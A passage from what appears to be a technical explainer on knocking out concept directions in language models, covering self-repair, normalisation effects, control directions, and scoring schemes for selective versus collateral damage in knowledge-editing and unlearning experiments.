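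The other likely reason is that many trivia questions take more than one step. They often give clues to a person or place that the model has to identify before it can answer. TriviaQA accuracy would then fall for the same reason as accuracy on the two-step questions. The two explanations lead to different predictions for "The capital of France is", which names its subject and offers no options. If the model needs the vectors to produce the answer, it should no longer complete the prompt with "Paris", but if it needs them only for the extra step, it still should. Testing the model on the same one-step facts with and without options would help to distinguish the two explanations.

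The swap from France to China doesn't settle whether the model answers one-step questions automatically. It changed the answers to those questions, but it also added China, and later layers may have looked up Beijing in response. J-lens vectors carry clear content only from a little over a third of the way through the network. By then, according to Geva and colleagues' account, the model may already have retrieved Paris. The model might therefore still answer "Paris" if the researcher only removed France, even though adding China can lead it to answer "Beijing".

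The view may also be circular. The researchers suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "does not depend on J-lens vectors", in which case automatic tasks would survive by definition. The view is informative only if someone can say beforehand which tasks will survive, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task. For a new fact, the view therefore gives a researcher a reason to test several kinds of question, but no firm prediction about which will fail.

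### A small part of the representation does most of the work

J-lens vectors might have no special role if any direction that tracked the concept would work as well in a swap. To test this, the researchers built a second representation of each unspoken concept without using the J-lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. This is a form of difference of means.

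The researchers split each result into the best match they could build from 25 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The match accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. They then swapped concepts on 90 two-step questions, using one part at a time.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The part built from J-lens vectors | 61% |
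| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its clean-run values | 6% |

The clamp in the last row stops later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-lens part. With the clamp on, the effect almost disappeared, so the researchers conclude that the remainder had worked mostly through this write-back.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Holding the J-lens part at its clean-run values blocks the new concept, but also keeps the old one at full strength. The remainder may have some influence, but too little to overcome the intact signal for China. Holding the J-lens part at a neutral average would be a fairer test.

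A related experiment tested whether one part had more effect because the researchers had made larger changes to it. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it, and this time they scaled every change to the same size. Swapping along the J-lens part brought the new item into the model's top five words in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The J-lens part again made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance.

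These results help to reconcile the third view with Jiang's objection. If a direction accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of the squared length of the difference between the class means, removing it leaves 92 to 95 per cent of the distance between them. A new probe would still find the concept easily, as Jiang says. But later layers may read mostly the removed direction when they answer a two-step question. The surviving information rules out causal necessity, but not the narrower claim that this use of the information depends mainly on one part of the activation.

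### How well the results carry over to other models

Nanda's team reproduced only some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual swaps worked, as did a test on a word with a typo. Swapping the item the model was representing internally had a weak effect in the expected direction. The tests on arithmetic and on planning rhymes in poetry failed, which Nanda says could be because his team made mistakes or because the model is less capable.

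He also warns that J-lens vectors are noisier tools for changing a model than for reading it. Each vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it deletes only a fraction of the concept. Pushing the activation in the opposite direction can compensate, but it also magnifies the vector's error. His team saw this with a group of Chinese tokens, meaning roughly "what does this mean?", that become active when Qwen processes an ambiguous sentence. Removing them did very little, while pushing against them made the model worse at detecting puns and rhymes. A null result from knocking out a J-lens vector may therefore mean only that the vector was slightly inaccurate.

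The J-lens reportedly doesn't work on GPT-2. In an informal test on the smallest version, it was worse than the ordinary unembedding at identifying the model's next word at all 11 layers, and on the next size up it was worse at 22 of 23. The test used a J-lens fitted on 30 text sequences, compared with Anthropic's thousand, and scored it on 60 prompts. The small fitting sample probably doesn't explain the result, because refitting on 150 sequences changed little and Nanda's team used only 25 prompts. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the test measured how well the J-lens reads activations, not the effect of swapping or removing a fact.

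### When one word is not enough

Many concepts have no single-token name and therefore no J-lens vector, which Anthropic's researchers think explains some of their failed swaps. Even a concept with a one-word name may be spread over several vectors. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) found this with flags and capitals in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text.

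The researchers showed the model the Canadian flag and asked which country it represents. Swapping the single vectors for Canada and Australia changed the answer to Australia. When they asked for the country's capital instead, the same swap left the answer at Ottawa. Swapping 25 J-lens vectors for each country changed it to Canberra.

For this larger intervention, they ran the model on both flags. They took the part of the Canadian activation that lies along any of the chosen vectors and replaced it with the same part of the Australian one:

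h' = (I − P)h(Canada) + P·h(Australia)

P is the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation along the chosen vectors. To choose them, Huang and Wang started from the difference between the activation for one country and the average for the others. They repeatedly added whichever J-lens vector best matched the part of that difference not yet accounted for. For Canada, the chosen vectors included those for "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple".

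Across pairs of flags, five vectors per country chosen in this way redirected nearly every answer about capitals. About eight vectors per country that covered only forms of the name, such as "Canadian" or the Chinese word for Canada, redirected fewer than half of those answers. On questions about the country itself, replacing only the component along the name vectors redirected nearly every answer.

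The larger swap on the Canadian flag shows that recalling the country's capital depends on information about the country, but on more of it than one vector carries. A researcher who tested only the single-vector swap would conclude that the country direction matters for naming the country and not for recalling its capital. This seriously complicates the third view, because some apparent differences between uses may only reflect how much of the concept the researcher changed.

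The comparison is imperfect because the larger intervention copies values from a real run on the Australian flag, while the single-vector swap only rearranges what is already in the Canadian activation. Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals when choosing vectors for these questions, but vectors fitted to the whole difference between countries could still carry some information about the capital.

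They also define separate tests for necessity and sufficiency, using questions that the model answers correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a plain grey one. To test necessity, they run the model on the real image but replace the component along the chosen vectors with its value from the grey run. The example passes if the answer becomes wrong. To test sufficiency, they put the component from the real image into the grey run, and the example passes if the answer becomes right. The necessity and sufficiency rates are the shares of eligible examples that pass each test, and a joint rate combines the two.

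Running both tests is better than running a knockout alone, because the second test can show that a component carries enough information to produce the answer. But the necessity test has the limit that Jiang identified, because any information the model has taken from the flag that lies outside the chosen vectors stays in the activation.

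## Why the correct answer can survive a knockout

A model may still answer "Paris" after a researcher removes its direction for France. The model may not use that direction for this answer, or other components may supply the same fact. Later layers may change their output to compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. The model may also work out the answer from related knowledge, such as the country's language or landmarks. These causes can occur together, but each should lead to a different result in a follow-up test.

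| Why the answer survives | What a follow-up test would show |
|---|---|
| The researcher removed the wrong direction | Pushing along the direction, or swapping in another country, doesn't change the answer either |
| Other components carry the same fact | They contribute as much as in the clean run, and the answer fails only when the researcher removes them too |
| Later layers compensate | They contribute more to the answer, or oppose it less, than in the clean run |
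| The model rebuilds the fact | The answer fails once the researcher also removes the related knowledge |

### How later layers make up for a loss

Wang and colleagues reported self-repair in GPT-2 small in 2022. When they disabled the attention heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, "backup" heads did the copying instead. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer added to the answer's score.

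In one example, when attention layer 18 was replaced, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer's score than it had in the clean run. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

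The MLP effect can occur without any other component replacing what the missing layer did. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the answer's score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the MLP no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text and measured the repair like this:

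self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the answer's score through the unembedding, ignoring how later layers use that output. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete. The amount of repair for the same head varied widely from token to token, and was sometimes so large that removing the head improved the prediction. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which ones depended on the prompt, so a researcher can't identify them once and disable the same set for every test.

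One possible reason is that several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it. If a researcher removes that head, the signal that triggers the job is still in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads start copying names when they receive the input that the main heads normally read. However, heads that do very basic work, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

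These measurements apply only partly to a knockout of France. Removing the direction at the token "France" has no direct effect on the answer, because the model's answer comes from the last token. A better sign of repair at "France" is the return of the component along the removed direction in later layers. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether self-repair restores features or only the answer's score.

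### The effect of rescaling

Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron. Before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step that the three-axis toy model left out. The usual method in recent models is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(z) = (z / σ)G, where σ is the square root of the average of the squared numbers in z

G multiplies each number by a fixed amount learned in training. Since σ is proportional to the vector's length, a shorter vector is scaled up more.

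In the toy model, removing the France axis from (3, 2, 1) shortens the vector from 3.74 to 2.24. Rescaling therefore makes the remaining components 1.67 times as large (3.74/2.24) as they would be on the clean run's scale.

| | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 5.8 | 3 |
| France removed, clean run's scale kept | 2.8 | 3 |
| France removed, vector rescaled | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Paris regains 1.9 of the 3 points it lost, but the model still answers "Rome", whose probability rises from 43 to 52 per cent while Paris's rises only from 35 to 37. A researcher who tracked only the score for Paris would report a large repair. Rushing and Nanda reduce this problem by first subtracting the average score over all words. In the toy example, the apparent repair becomes 0.4 of 1.5 points.

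RMSNorm in the final layer multiplies every word's score by the same number, so it widens the gaps between scores without changing their order. This can explain why a score drops less than expected, but not why "Paris" still has the highest score. LayerNorm, an older method, adds a learned constant after rescaling, which could change the top word when scores are close. Models also rescale the stream before each attention and MLP layer, where a change of scale can affect which neurons fire.

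Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Zeroing a component shortens the vector at the point of removal, because its squared length falls by (h·u)². Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation at its value from the clean run.

### Layers that reverse each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in undamaged models. They compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern, and layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

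The researchers then changed how much of the earlier layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it made the reversal stronger. When they removed it, the next layer added something similar to what was missing, and this effect was strongest early in the network. They warn that such extreme changes don't occur in normal use, and that other self-repair mechanisms may be responsible.

They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes along the fifty most prominent directions in the previous layer's output. The responses clustered around −1 and 0.5 times the change. If a knockout removes a component of 6 along a direction where the response is −1, the next layer adds about 6 back, restoring the component. Where the response is 0.5, the next layer removes another 3, bringing the total loss to 9.

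The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and Patrawala and colleagues didn't test facts or match the directions to concepts. Still, the estimate gives a specific reason to repeat a knockout after every layer. It also suggests one way a probe can lead to the wrong direction, which is by detecting a concept that the next layer is about to cancel.

### Removing fifteen name features

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a result that looks like strong evidence for redundancy. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The prompt contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to recall a stored fact.

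Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 at the last token. For each of 16 names, the autoencoder had at least one feature that fired strongly when that name was the answer. Removing one such feature cut the right name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits (scores before softmax) on prompts where the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average lead across all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33 and left 98.4 per cent of answers correct, the same share as after removing one.

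Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways, but removing fifteen features is a weaker test than it sounds. The ten features the paper describes individually belong to ten different names, so removing fifteen may take away only about one feature for the name a given prompt needs, and a loss of 0.67 is rarely enough to overturn a lead of 3.7. A proper test would remove many features for the same name. The removal also affected only the last token, so later heads could have copied the name again from earlier in the sentence.

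Two other results are relevant to choosing a direction. Among the ten features, removing the more selective ones tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still fired reliably, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

### Edited models that return to the original fact

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies stored facts in models edited by methods such as ROME. After one edit, the model gives the BBC as Tim Cook's employer. The researchers call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the original answer, here "Apple", when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of text on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the original answer came back after ROME and two later editing methods.

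| Text placed before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the original answer | 55% | 53% | 73% |
| The original answer repeated several times | 62% | 40% | 68% |
| A question that names the original answer | 38% | 37% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which an edited model had already returned to the original answer, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary edits fail. Each text also names that answer, so the model might be copying it. A useful control would name a company that Cook has never worked for. If the model repeated that name just as often, the results would provide little evidence about whether the original fact had survived.

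With the added text, the new answer was weaker at the subject's last token in the early layers. The original answer didn't build up there either, but certain attention heads in late layers brought it to the last token. Zeroing those heads in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the original answer's probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent.

The researchers also split the heads' output matrices into output directions called left singular vectors. Removing the 5 per cent that contributed most to the original answer lowered its probability from 61 to 53 per cent. The original answer was still more likely than the new one after either removal, so these heads were not its only source.

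Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern after being trained to forget certain subjects. An automatic search found strings of text that made the model answer again. Removing the top 10 per cent of the output directions then cut the original answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent. Simple copying is less likely here, but the strings could hint at the answer, and the test had only 50 prompts.

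### Working the answer out again

The toy model shows how related knowledge could be enough to produce the correct answer. After the France removal, Rome scores only slightly higher than Paris. If Rome were not in the vocabulary, Paris would score highest on "capital" and "western Europe" alone, even though nothing in the state would identify France. A real model has many more clues.

None of these self-repair experiments tested whether a model can rebuild a stored fact in this way. One test would be to remove Belgium's direction and ask for Belgium's capital. If the model answered "Paris" again, its correct answer for France was probably a good guess at a western European capital. Rebuilding should also work less well for obscure places, because the model knows few other facts about them.

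### The removals that would separate the three views

If one or a few components control each fact, a surviving answer means that the researcher removed the wrong ones, and removing better-chosen ones should be enough to change the answer. Jiang's objection implies that while the activations still identify France, we can't tell from a surviving answer whether the model needs that information. On the third view, this question may not depend on the removed direction, and the same knockout could still make the model answer a different question about France incorrectly.

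A good next step is to hold the France direction at a neutral value at every layer and token, then ask the model for the capital of France and ask it a two-step question that requires identifying France first. If both answers survived removal at one layer but fail under this test, later layers or other tokens were probably restoring the component. If only the two-step answer fails, that supports the third view.

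If both answers survive, the researcher can remove all the linear information about which country is present, again at every layer. If the answers then fail, but removing random subspaces of the same size does no harm, other directions were carrying the information, as Jiang would expect. The local view would gain support only if removing a few components specific to France had the same effect. If the model still answers "Paris" after the larger removal, it may be using nonlinear information or related knowledge.

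The researcher can also disable late heads that might be restoring the answer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, disables chosen heads by making them attend equally to the current token and every earlier one. The heads still produce output, but they can no longer attend selectively to "France".

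## How to tell selective damage from collateral damage

Suppose removing the France direction stops the model from answering "Paris". The model may have lost that one fact, everything it knows about France, its ability to name capitals, or its ability to produce the word "Paris". It would fail the target prompt in all four cases, so the researcher needs other prompts to tell them apart.

### What to ask besides the target question

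For "Paris is the capital of France", six sets of prompts cover the main possibilities.

| Test set | Example | What damage would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "The French seat of government is in" | The knockout reached the fact, not just one wording |
| Other facts about France | "The official language of France is" | The model has lost access to France in general |
| Other countries' capitals | "The capital of Italy is" | The knockout removed part of "capital", or something that all countries share |
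| Other routes to Paris | "The Louvre is in the city of" | The model has lost the city, or the word |
| The reversed question | "Paris is the capital of" | The damage goes beyond the route from France to Paris |
| Unrelated text | Ordinary encyclopedia paragraphs | The knockout harmed the model in general |

These sets overlap, so their results need to be interpreted together. The Louvre prompt doesn't mention France, but the model may still use France to answer it. A prompt about the Trojan prince who carried off Helen has nothing to do with the city, but its answer is "Paris". If the model fails on the Louvre prompt but gets the prince right, it can still produce the word but has lost something about the city.

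The answer to the reversed question is "France", so removing France's direction near the output may only stop the model from producing that word. If the model still answers the reversed question correctly, the knockout may have disrupted only one route to the fact, as ROME's edits do. Whether damage to the reversed question counts as collateral depends on whether the researcher claims to have removed the fact or only one route to it.

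### Why neighbouring facts suffer

A concept similar to France may share part of its direction, and the knockout takes that part too. Let v be the unit vector for a neighbouring concept, such as Belgium, and c its cosine with the removed direction u. Removing u leaves

v' = v − cu

The squared length of v' is 1 − c², so the neighbour loses a fraction c² of it. Its component along its original direction, v'·v, also falls from 1 to 1 − c². The loss is 4 per cent at a cosine of 0.2, 25 per cent at 0.5 and 64 per cent at 0.8. The sign of the cosine makes no difference, so a concept that points directly away from France would vanish.

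Whether this changes an answer depends on what later layers read. If a later layer scores an activation h by its dot product with some vector r, the knockout changes the score by

−(h·u)(r·u)

The change is large only if the activation has a large component along u and the later layer is sensitive to u. In the three-axis example, the Italian prompt had no France component, so nothing changed. A real prompt about Japan may be unaffected for the same reason, which makes it as weak a test as Trump was for the Obama neuron, and prompts about Belgium and Monaco are harder tests.

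Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derived a similar product to explain why models forget old facts when they learn new ones. In their associative-memory account, a matrix turns each subject's key into the direction of an answer, much as in ROME. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by

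η × [r(y)·(r(new answer) − r̄)] × [k(new subject)·k(old subject)]

Here η is the learning rate, r(y) is the unembedding row for y, and r̄ is the average row, weighted by the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If the model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan moves towards Greece in proportion to that overlap.

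To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on sets of 10,000 invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, some had random identifiers, and others mixed the two. As the average cosine similarity to real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the drop in performance on facts the model had known grew from 2.1 percentage points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. Training on a million places with realistic names caused a drop of 39 points, while a million with random identifiers caused a drop of at most 4.

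Kaplan and colleagues developed this account for fine-tuning, which writes new facts into the weights. They say it predicts which facts are damaged most, but not how badly. In a knockout, the removed direction would take the place of the new subject's key, so a researcher could rank countries by their component along u in the clean run and predict that the model will get their capitals wrong in roughly that order. The account also implies that answers with a small lead over the runner-up fail first, so the test should use capitals that the model names with similar confidence.

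### One language among twenty

Vectors for concepts of the same kind can overlap a great deal. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used J-lens vectors for twenty languages in Qwen3.6-27B, and their average pairwise cosine was 0.50. The target was the language of a passage in the prompt, not a stored fact.

Each prompt gave a table matching four languages to letters, followed by a passage, and asked for the letter that matched the passage's language. Mazaheri copied the residual stream at layer 39 of 64, over the last few tokens, into the original prompt from one with a different language and a different table. If the copy carried the language across, the model should answer with that language's letter from the original table. It gave that letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than it gave the other wrong letters on average, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts.

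The next step was to remove one direction from the copied activation and measure how much of this effect disappeared. The ranges below cover three ways of pairing the prompts.

| Direction removed at layer 39 | Size of the change to the activation | Fall in predicted answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The copied language's own vector | 13.63 | 11.3 to 19.3 |
| The same vector, orthogonalised against the other nineteen | 9.50 | 12.7 to 21.3 |
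| A random direction, scaled to match | 13.63 | −1.3 to 0.7 |
| Other languages' vectors, on average | 9.6 | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| The most damaging other language | not given | 1.4 to 4.2 |

Orthogonalising one language's vector against the other nineteen removes the part that is a linear combination of them. Removing the remaining direction from an activation doesn't change the activation's components along the other languages.

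This matters because the plain removal affects the other languages more than the c² rule alone suggests. Under that rule, each of their vectors loses a quarter of its squared length. But the activation's component along the copied language averaged 13.63, and removing it subtracts about half of that, 6.8, from the component along a typical rival, which was about 9.6. The removal therefore cuts the rival's component by roughly 70 per cent. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, but it means the plain removal could have worked by deleting something common to all languages. The orthogonalised removal did at least as much damage without changing the rivals' components. It also changed the activation by almost the same amount as removing a rival did, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference in damage.

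Removing the language's own vector reduced the effect by only 33 to 46 per cent at layer 39 and by 19 to 37 per cent at layer 42. In a smaller run at layer 39, it reduced the effect by exactly half. At least half of the effect therefore remained, and Mazaheri could not identify what accounted for it.

This experiment tests whether the damage is specific to one concept, but not what else the model lost. To test that, Mazaheri asked whether the same passage contained a question mark, which doesn't depend on its language. Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 39 with an average cut accuracy at naming the language from 98 to 38 per cent, while accuracy on the question-mark question rose by 8 points. Zeroing that layer's MLP output instead lowered accuracy on the question-mark question by 22 points and left accuracy on the language questions unchanged. Because accuracy on the control question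 can fall, it is informative that it didn't fall when the residual stream was replaced. A knockout of France could include similar prompts that mention France but require no knowledge of it.

### What each control direction rules out

Intervening along a random direction tests whether any small disturbance would have had the same effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction for declining to answer. Its controls in Qwen3-4B were random unit vectors whose cosines with that direction were within about 0.02 of zero. Intervening along them had no systematic effect on how often the model declined, though the check used only one run.

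Removing a random direction can change a model's output without changing the behaviour of interest. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a behaviour's direction at all 80 layers of a model, in two tests of 50 prompts each. The behaviour appeared in 21 and 23 completions with nothing removed, 19 and 23 after removing a random direction, and 9 and 5 after removing the fitted direction. But removing the random direction also changed the wording of 42 and 44 completions, so counting every changed completion as damage would have shown a lot of damage in the control.

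The main weakness of random directions is that they remove so little variance. On average, a random direction in a stream of 5,120 numbers holds 1/5,120 of the total, or 0.02 per cent. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared random directions with one fitted to ratings of text. In five sets of activations, the fitted direction held between 1.63 and 4.82 per cent of the variance. Random directions averaged between 0.049 and 0.259 per cent, so even the closest of these figures differ by a factor of six.

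One remedy is a norm-matched control, which scales the random change up to the size of the real one. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used this control in an experiment that repaired errors instead of causing them. It took 72 altered prompts that the model got wrong and moved the activation at one layer halfway back to its value on the unaltered prompt. This corrected 51.4 per cent of the answers. Steps of the same length in random directions corrected 2.8 per cent, and random steps at right angles to the repair corrected 1.6 per cent, so the length of the step can't account for the repair.

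In a knockout, matching the norm of the change along a random direction means doing more than removing that direction's component. Suppose removing France changes the activation by 6, but the component along the random direction is only 0.5. Subtracting 6 would push that component to −5.5, a value ordinary text might never produce. If this does little damage, size alone is a poor explanation for the damage from removing France. If it does a lot, the unnatural activation may be the only reason.

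A variance-matched control avoids that problem. The researcher looks for a direction unrelated to France along which activations vary as much as they do along u, for example by combining principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Removing this direction deletes a comparable amount of natural variation, so the control avoids the fault that Jiang's variance check detects in a knockout, which is removing too little.

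None of these controls rules out that removing any country's direction would stop the model from answering "Paris". Testing this requires a wrong-concept control, such as removing the direction for Germany or Japan, found by the same method as the one for France. It is better to test many countries than one, and to check the worst result as well as the average, which can hide an exception. In Mazaheri's experiment, removing another country's direction did no damage on average, but the worst one did a little.

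Another control is to fit a direction to the same texts with their ratings shuffled. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization* did this and found that removing the shuffled direction barely affected a probe's accuracy. This suggests that the real direction's effect came from the ratings and not from the fitting procedure itself, although the test measured only probe accuracy and not changes in the model's output.

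### A test with three conditions

Even with test sets and controls in place, a researcher must decide what counts as a pass. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) set three conditions that a result must meet together. They looked for SAE features that detect grammatical errors, rather than facts, and switched off sets of these features instead of a single direction. Their data were pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word.

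If the features detect errors, switching them off should make the ungrammatical sentences more likely. The conditions are:

- **Effect:** ungrammatical sentences become more likely, by more than when the researchers switch off the same number of random features.
- **Stability:** the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and does not differ significantly from the random control.
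- **Preference:** the result favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than in the random control.

Hardy and Padó tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, 78 combinations in all. The effect condition held with statistical significance in 59 combinations, but all three conditions held in only one, which was in GPT-2. Most of the features that seemed to detect errors also affected correct sentences, so someone who measured only the intended effect would have counted 59 successes instead of one.

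The preference condition is stricter than its description suggests. Its formula compares the two sentences after the removal, without subtracting the gap between them before it. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the removal raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. The removal still failed the condition because the grammatical sentences remained more likely. But this flaw doesn't explain the main result, since only 7 of the 78 combinations significantly passed both the effect and stability conditions.

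The stability condition has the opposite fault, because a small test set makes it easy to find no significant difference. It is safer to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the confidence interval for the measured loss stays below it.

For the France knockout, the effect condition would require "Paris" to lose more probability than it does under the control directions. The stability condition would require the other test sets to lose almost nothing beyond what they lose under the controls. The preference condition would require the target's loss, measured from the clean run, to exceed the neighbours' loss by a wider margin than under the controls.

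### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

Other facts about the same entity are often the hardest to leave intact. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether they stay intact when one attribute of the entity is changed. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still names French as the language spoken there. To do this, the researcher copies part of the activation at "Tokyo" into the activation at "Paris". This swap can cover several directions or features.

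*HyperDAS* (2025) defines RAVEL's cause score as the share of interventions that successfully change the targeted attribute, and its isolation score as the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

The average of the cause and isolation scores can be misleading. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. Copying Tokyo's whole activation could score close to 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, which gives about the same average. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that uses RAVEL to test the continents, countries and languages of cities, found that copying the whole vector failed to separate these attributes. A method that learns which subspace to copy was more successful in the middle layers.

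Researchers still use the test. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. The training penalised failures to change the language and any change to the city's continent, country, latitude, longitude or time zone. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows *MIB*'s scoring, in which half the test pairs are about the attribute the intervention is meant to change.

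The isolation score applies directly to a knockout. The cause score is weaker because a knockout doesn't specify a new answer, so any disturbance that changes "Paris" to something else would count as a success. The experiment therefore needs control directions to compensate for this weakness.

A precise edit can still get a low isolation score. If the model works out a city's language from its country, moving Paris to Japan should change the language to Japanese, yet RAVEL counts that as a failure. Anthropic's swap of France for China changed the capital, language and continent together, which would also score badly. Such a model may not allow the country to be changed at that point without affecting the facts that depend on it.

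### Low recall without selective forgetting

An intervention can get a very low score on the target by breaking the model. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on the personal details of 5,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom the model was supposed to forget. The model worked as an agent that reasoned in steps and could call search tools. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's output or in the tools' results.

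One method, which retrains some of the weights, cut the leak rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.682 to 0.175 for people the model should forget and from 0.737 to 0.183 for people it should remember. The method therefore damaged recall of both groups almost equally.

The researchers also edited activations at layer 16, using a slightly different leak rate that gives credit for partial answers.

| Edit | Leak rate, people to forget | Change in leak rate, people to keep | Agent runs that broke down |
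|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | – | 46% |
| Subtracting one difference-of-means direction | 0.749 | +0.015 | 28% |
| Removing four directions | 0.015 | −0.784 | 100% |
| Moving against a nonlinear probe | 0.000 | −0.797 | 100% |

Subtracting one direction did no harm but didn't help, while the two stronger edits broke the agent. The directions separated a whole group of people from the rest, so the failure is weak evidence about single facts. Random noise of a similar size barely changed the leak rate, so the stronger edits did more than add noise.

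In other runs, the details were in a searchable store rather than in the weights. After the stronger edits, the agent often made a sensible plan and then searched for a placeholder instead of the person's name. The leak rate fell even though the edits didn't change the store.

A model can also score low on recall while retaining the knowledge. Yu and colleagues trained a version of Llama to say that it didn't know the details. Its leak rate as an agent fell to 0.068, but it still picked the true detail from four options 95 per cent of the time. The paraphrases in a knockout test should therefore include multiple-choice questions.

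*K-Bench* combines forgetting, retention and stability into one score:

(1 − leak rate for people to forget) × (1 − size of the change for people to keep) × (1 − added breakdowns)

A combined score of 1 is perfect, and complete failure on any part gives 0, but an edit that partly fails can still score higher than no edit. In Mistral-7B, removing four directions lowered the leak rate by 0.335 (from 0.514 to 0.179) for people the model should forget and by 0.376 for people it should keep. The edited model scored 0.507, and the unedited model scored 0.486. The separate leak rates are needed to see that the edit wasn't selective, since the rate fell at least as much for the people to keep.

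### A scored example

In an invented experiment, a researcher removes France's direction at every layer and token. As a control, she does the same for twenty other countries, one at a time, and averages the results. The test of other capitals in each control run excludes the country whose direction was removed. With no direction removed, the model answers every prompt correctly.

| Test set | Prompts | Correct without France's direction | Correct under the control | Extra loss |
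|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 20 | 3 | 19 | 80 points |
| Other facts about France | 40 | 22 | 38 | 40 points |
| Other capitals | 50 | 46 | 48 | 4 points |
| Other routes to Paris | 20 | 17 | 19 | 10 points |
| Reversed question | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 points |

Prediction error on unrelated text rises by 0.5 per cent in both cases, so there is no sign of extra general harm.

How selective a knockout appears depends on which neighbouring facts the researcher tests. The knockout changed 17 of the 20 target answers, for a cause score of 0.85. Testing only on other capitals gives an isolation score of 46/50, or 0.92, and the average of the two scores is about 0.89. Testing only on other facts about France gives an isolation score of 0.55 and an average of 0.70.

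Suppose the researcher had decided to accept an extra loss of up to 5 points. The other capitals pass on average, but the other facts about France clearly fail. The 10-point losses on the last two sets come from two prompts and one prompt respectively, which is too few to support a conclusion. The damage is therefore fairly selective for France as a country, but not for the fact about its capital.

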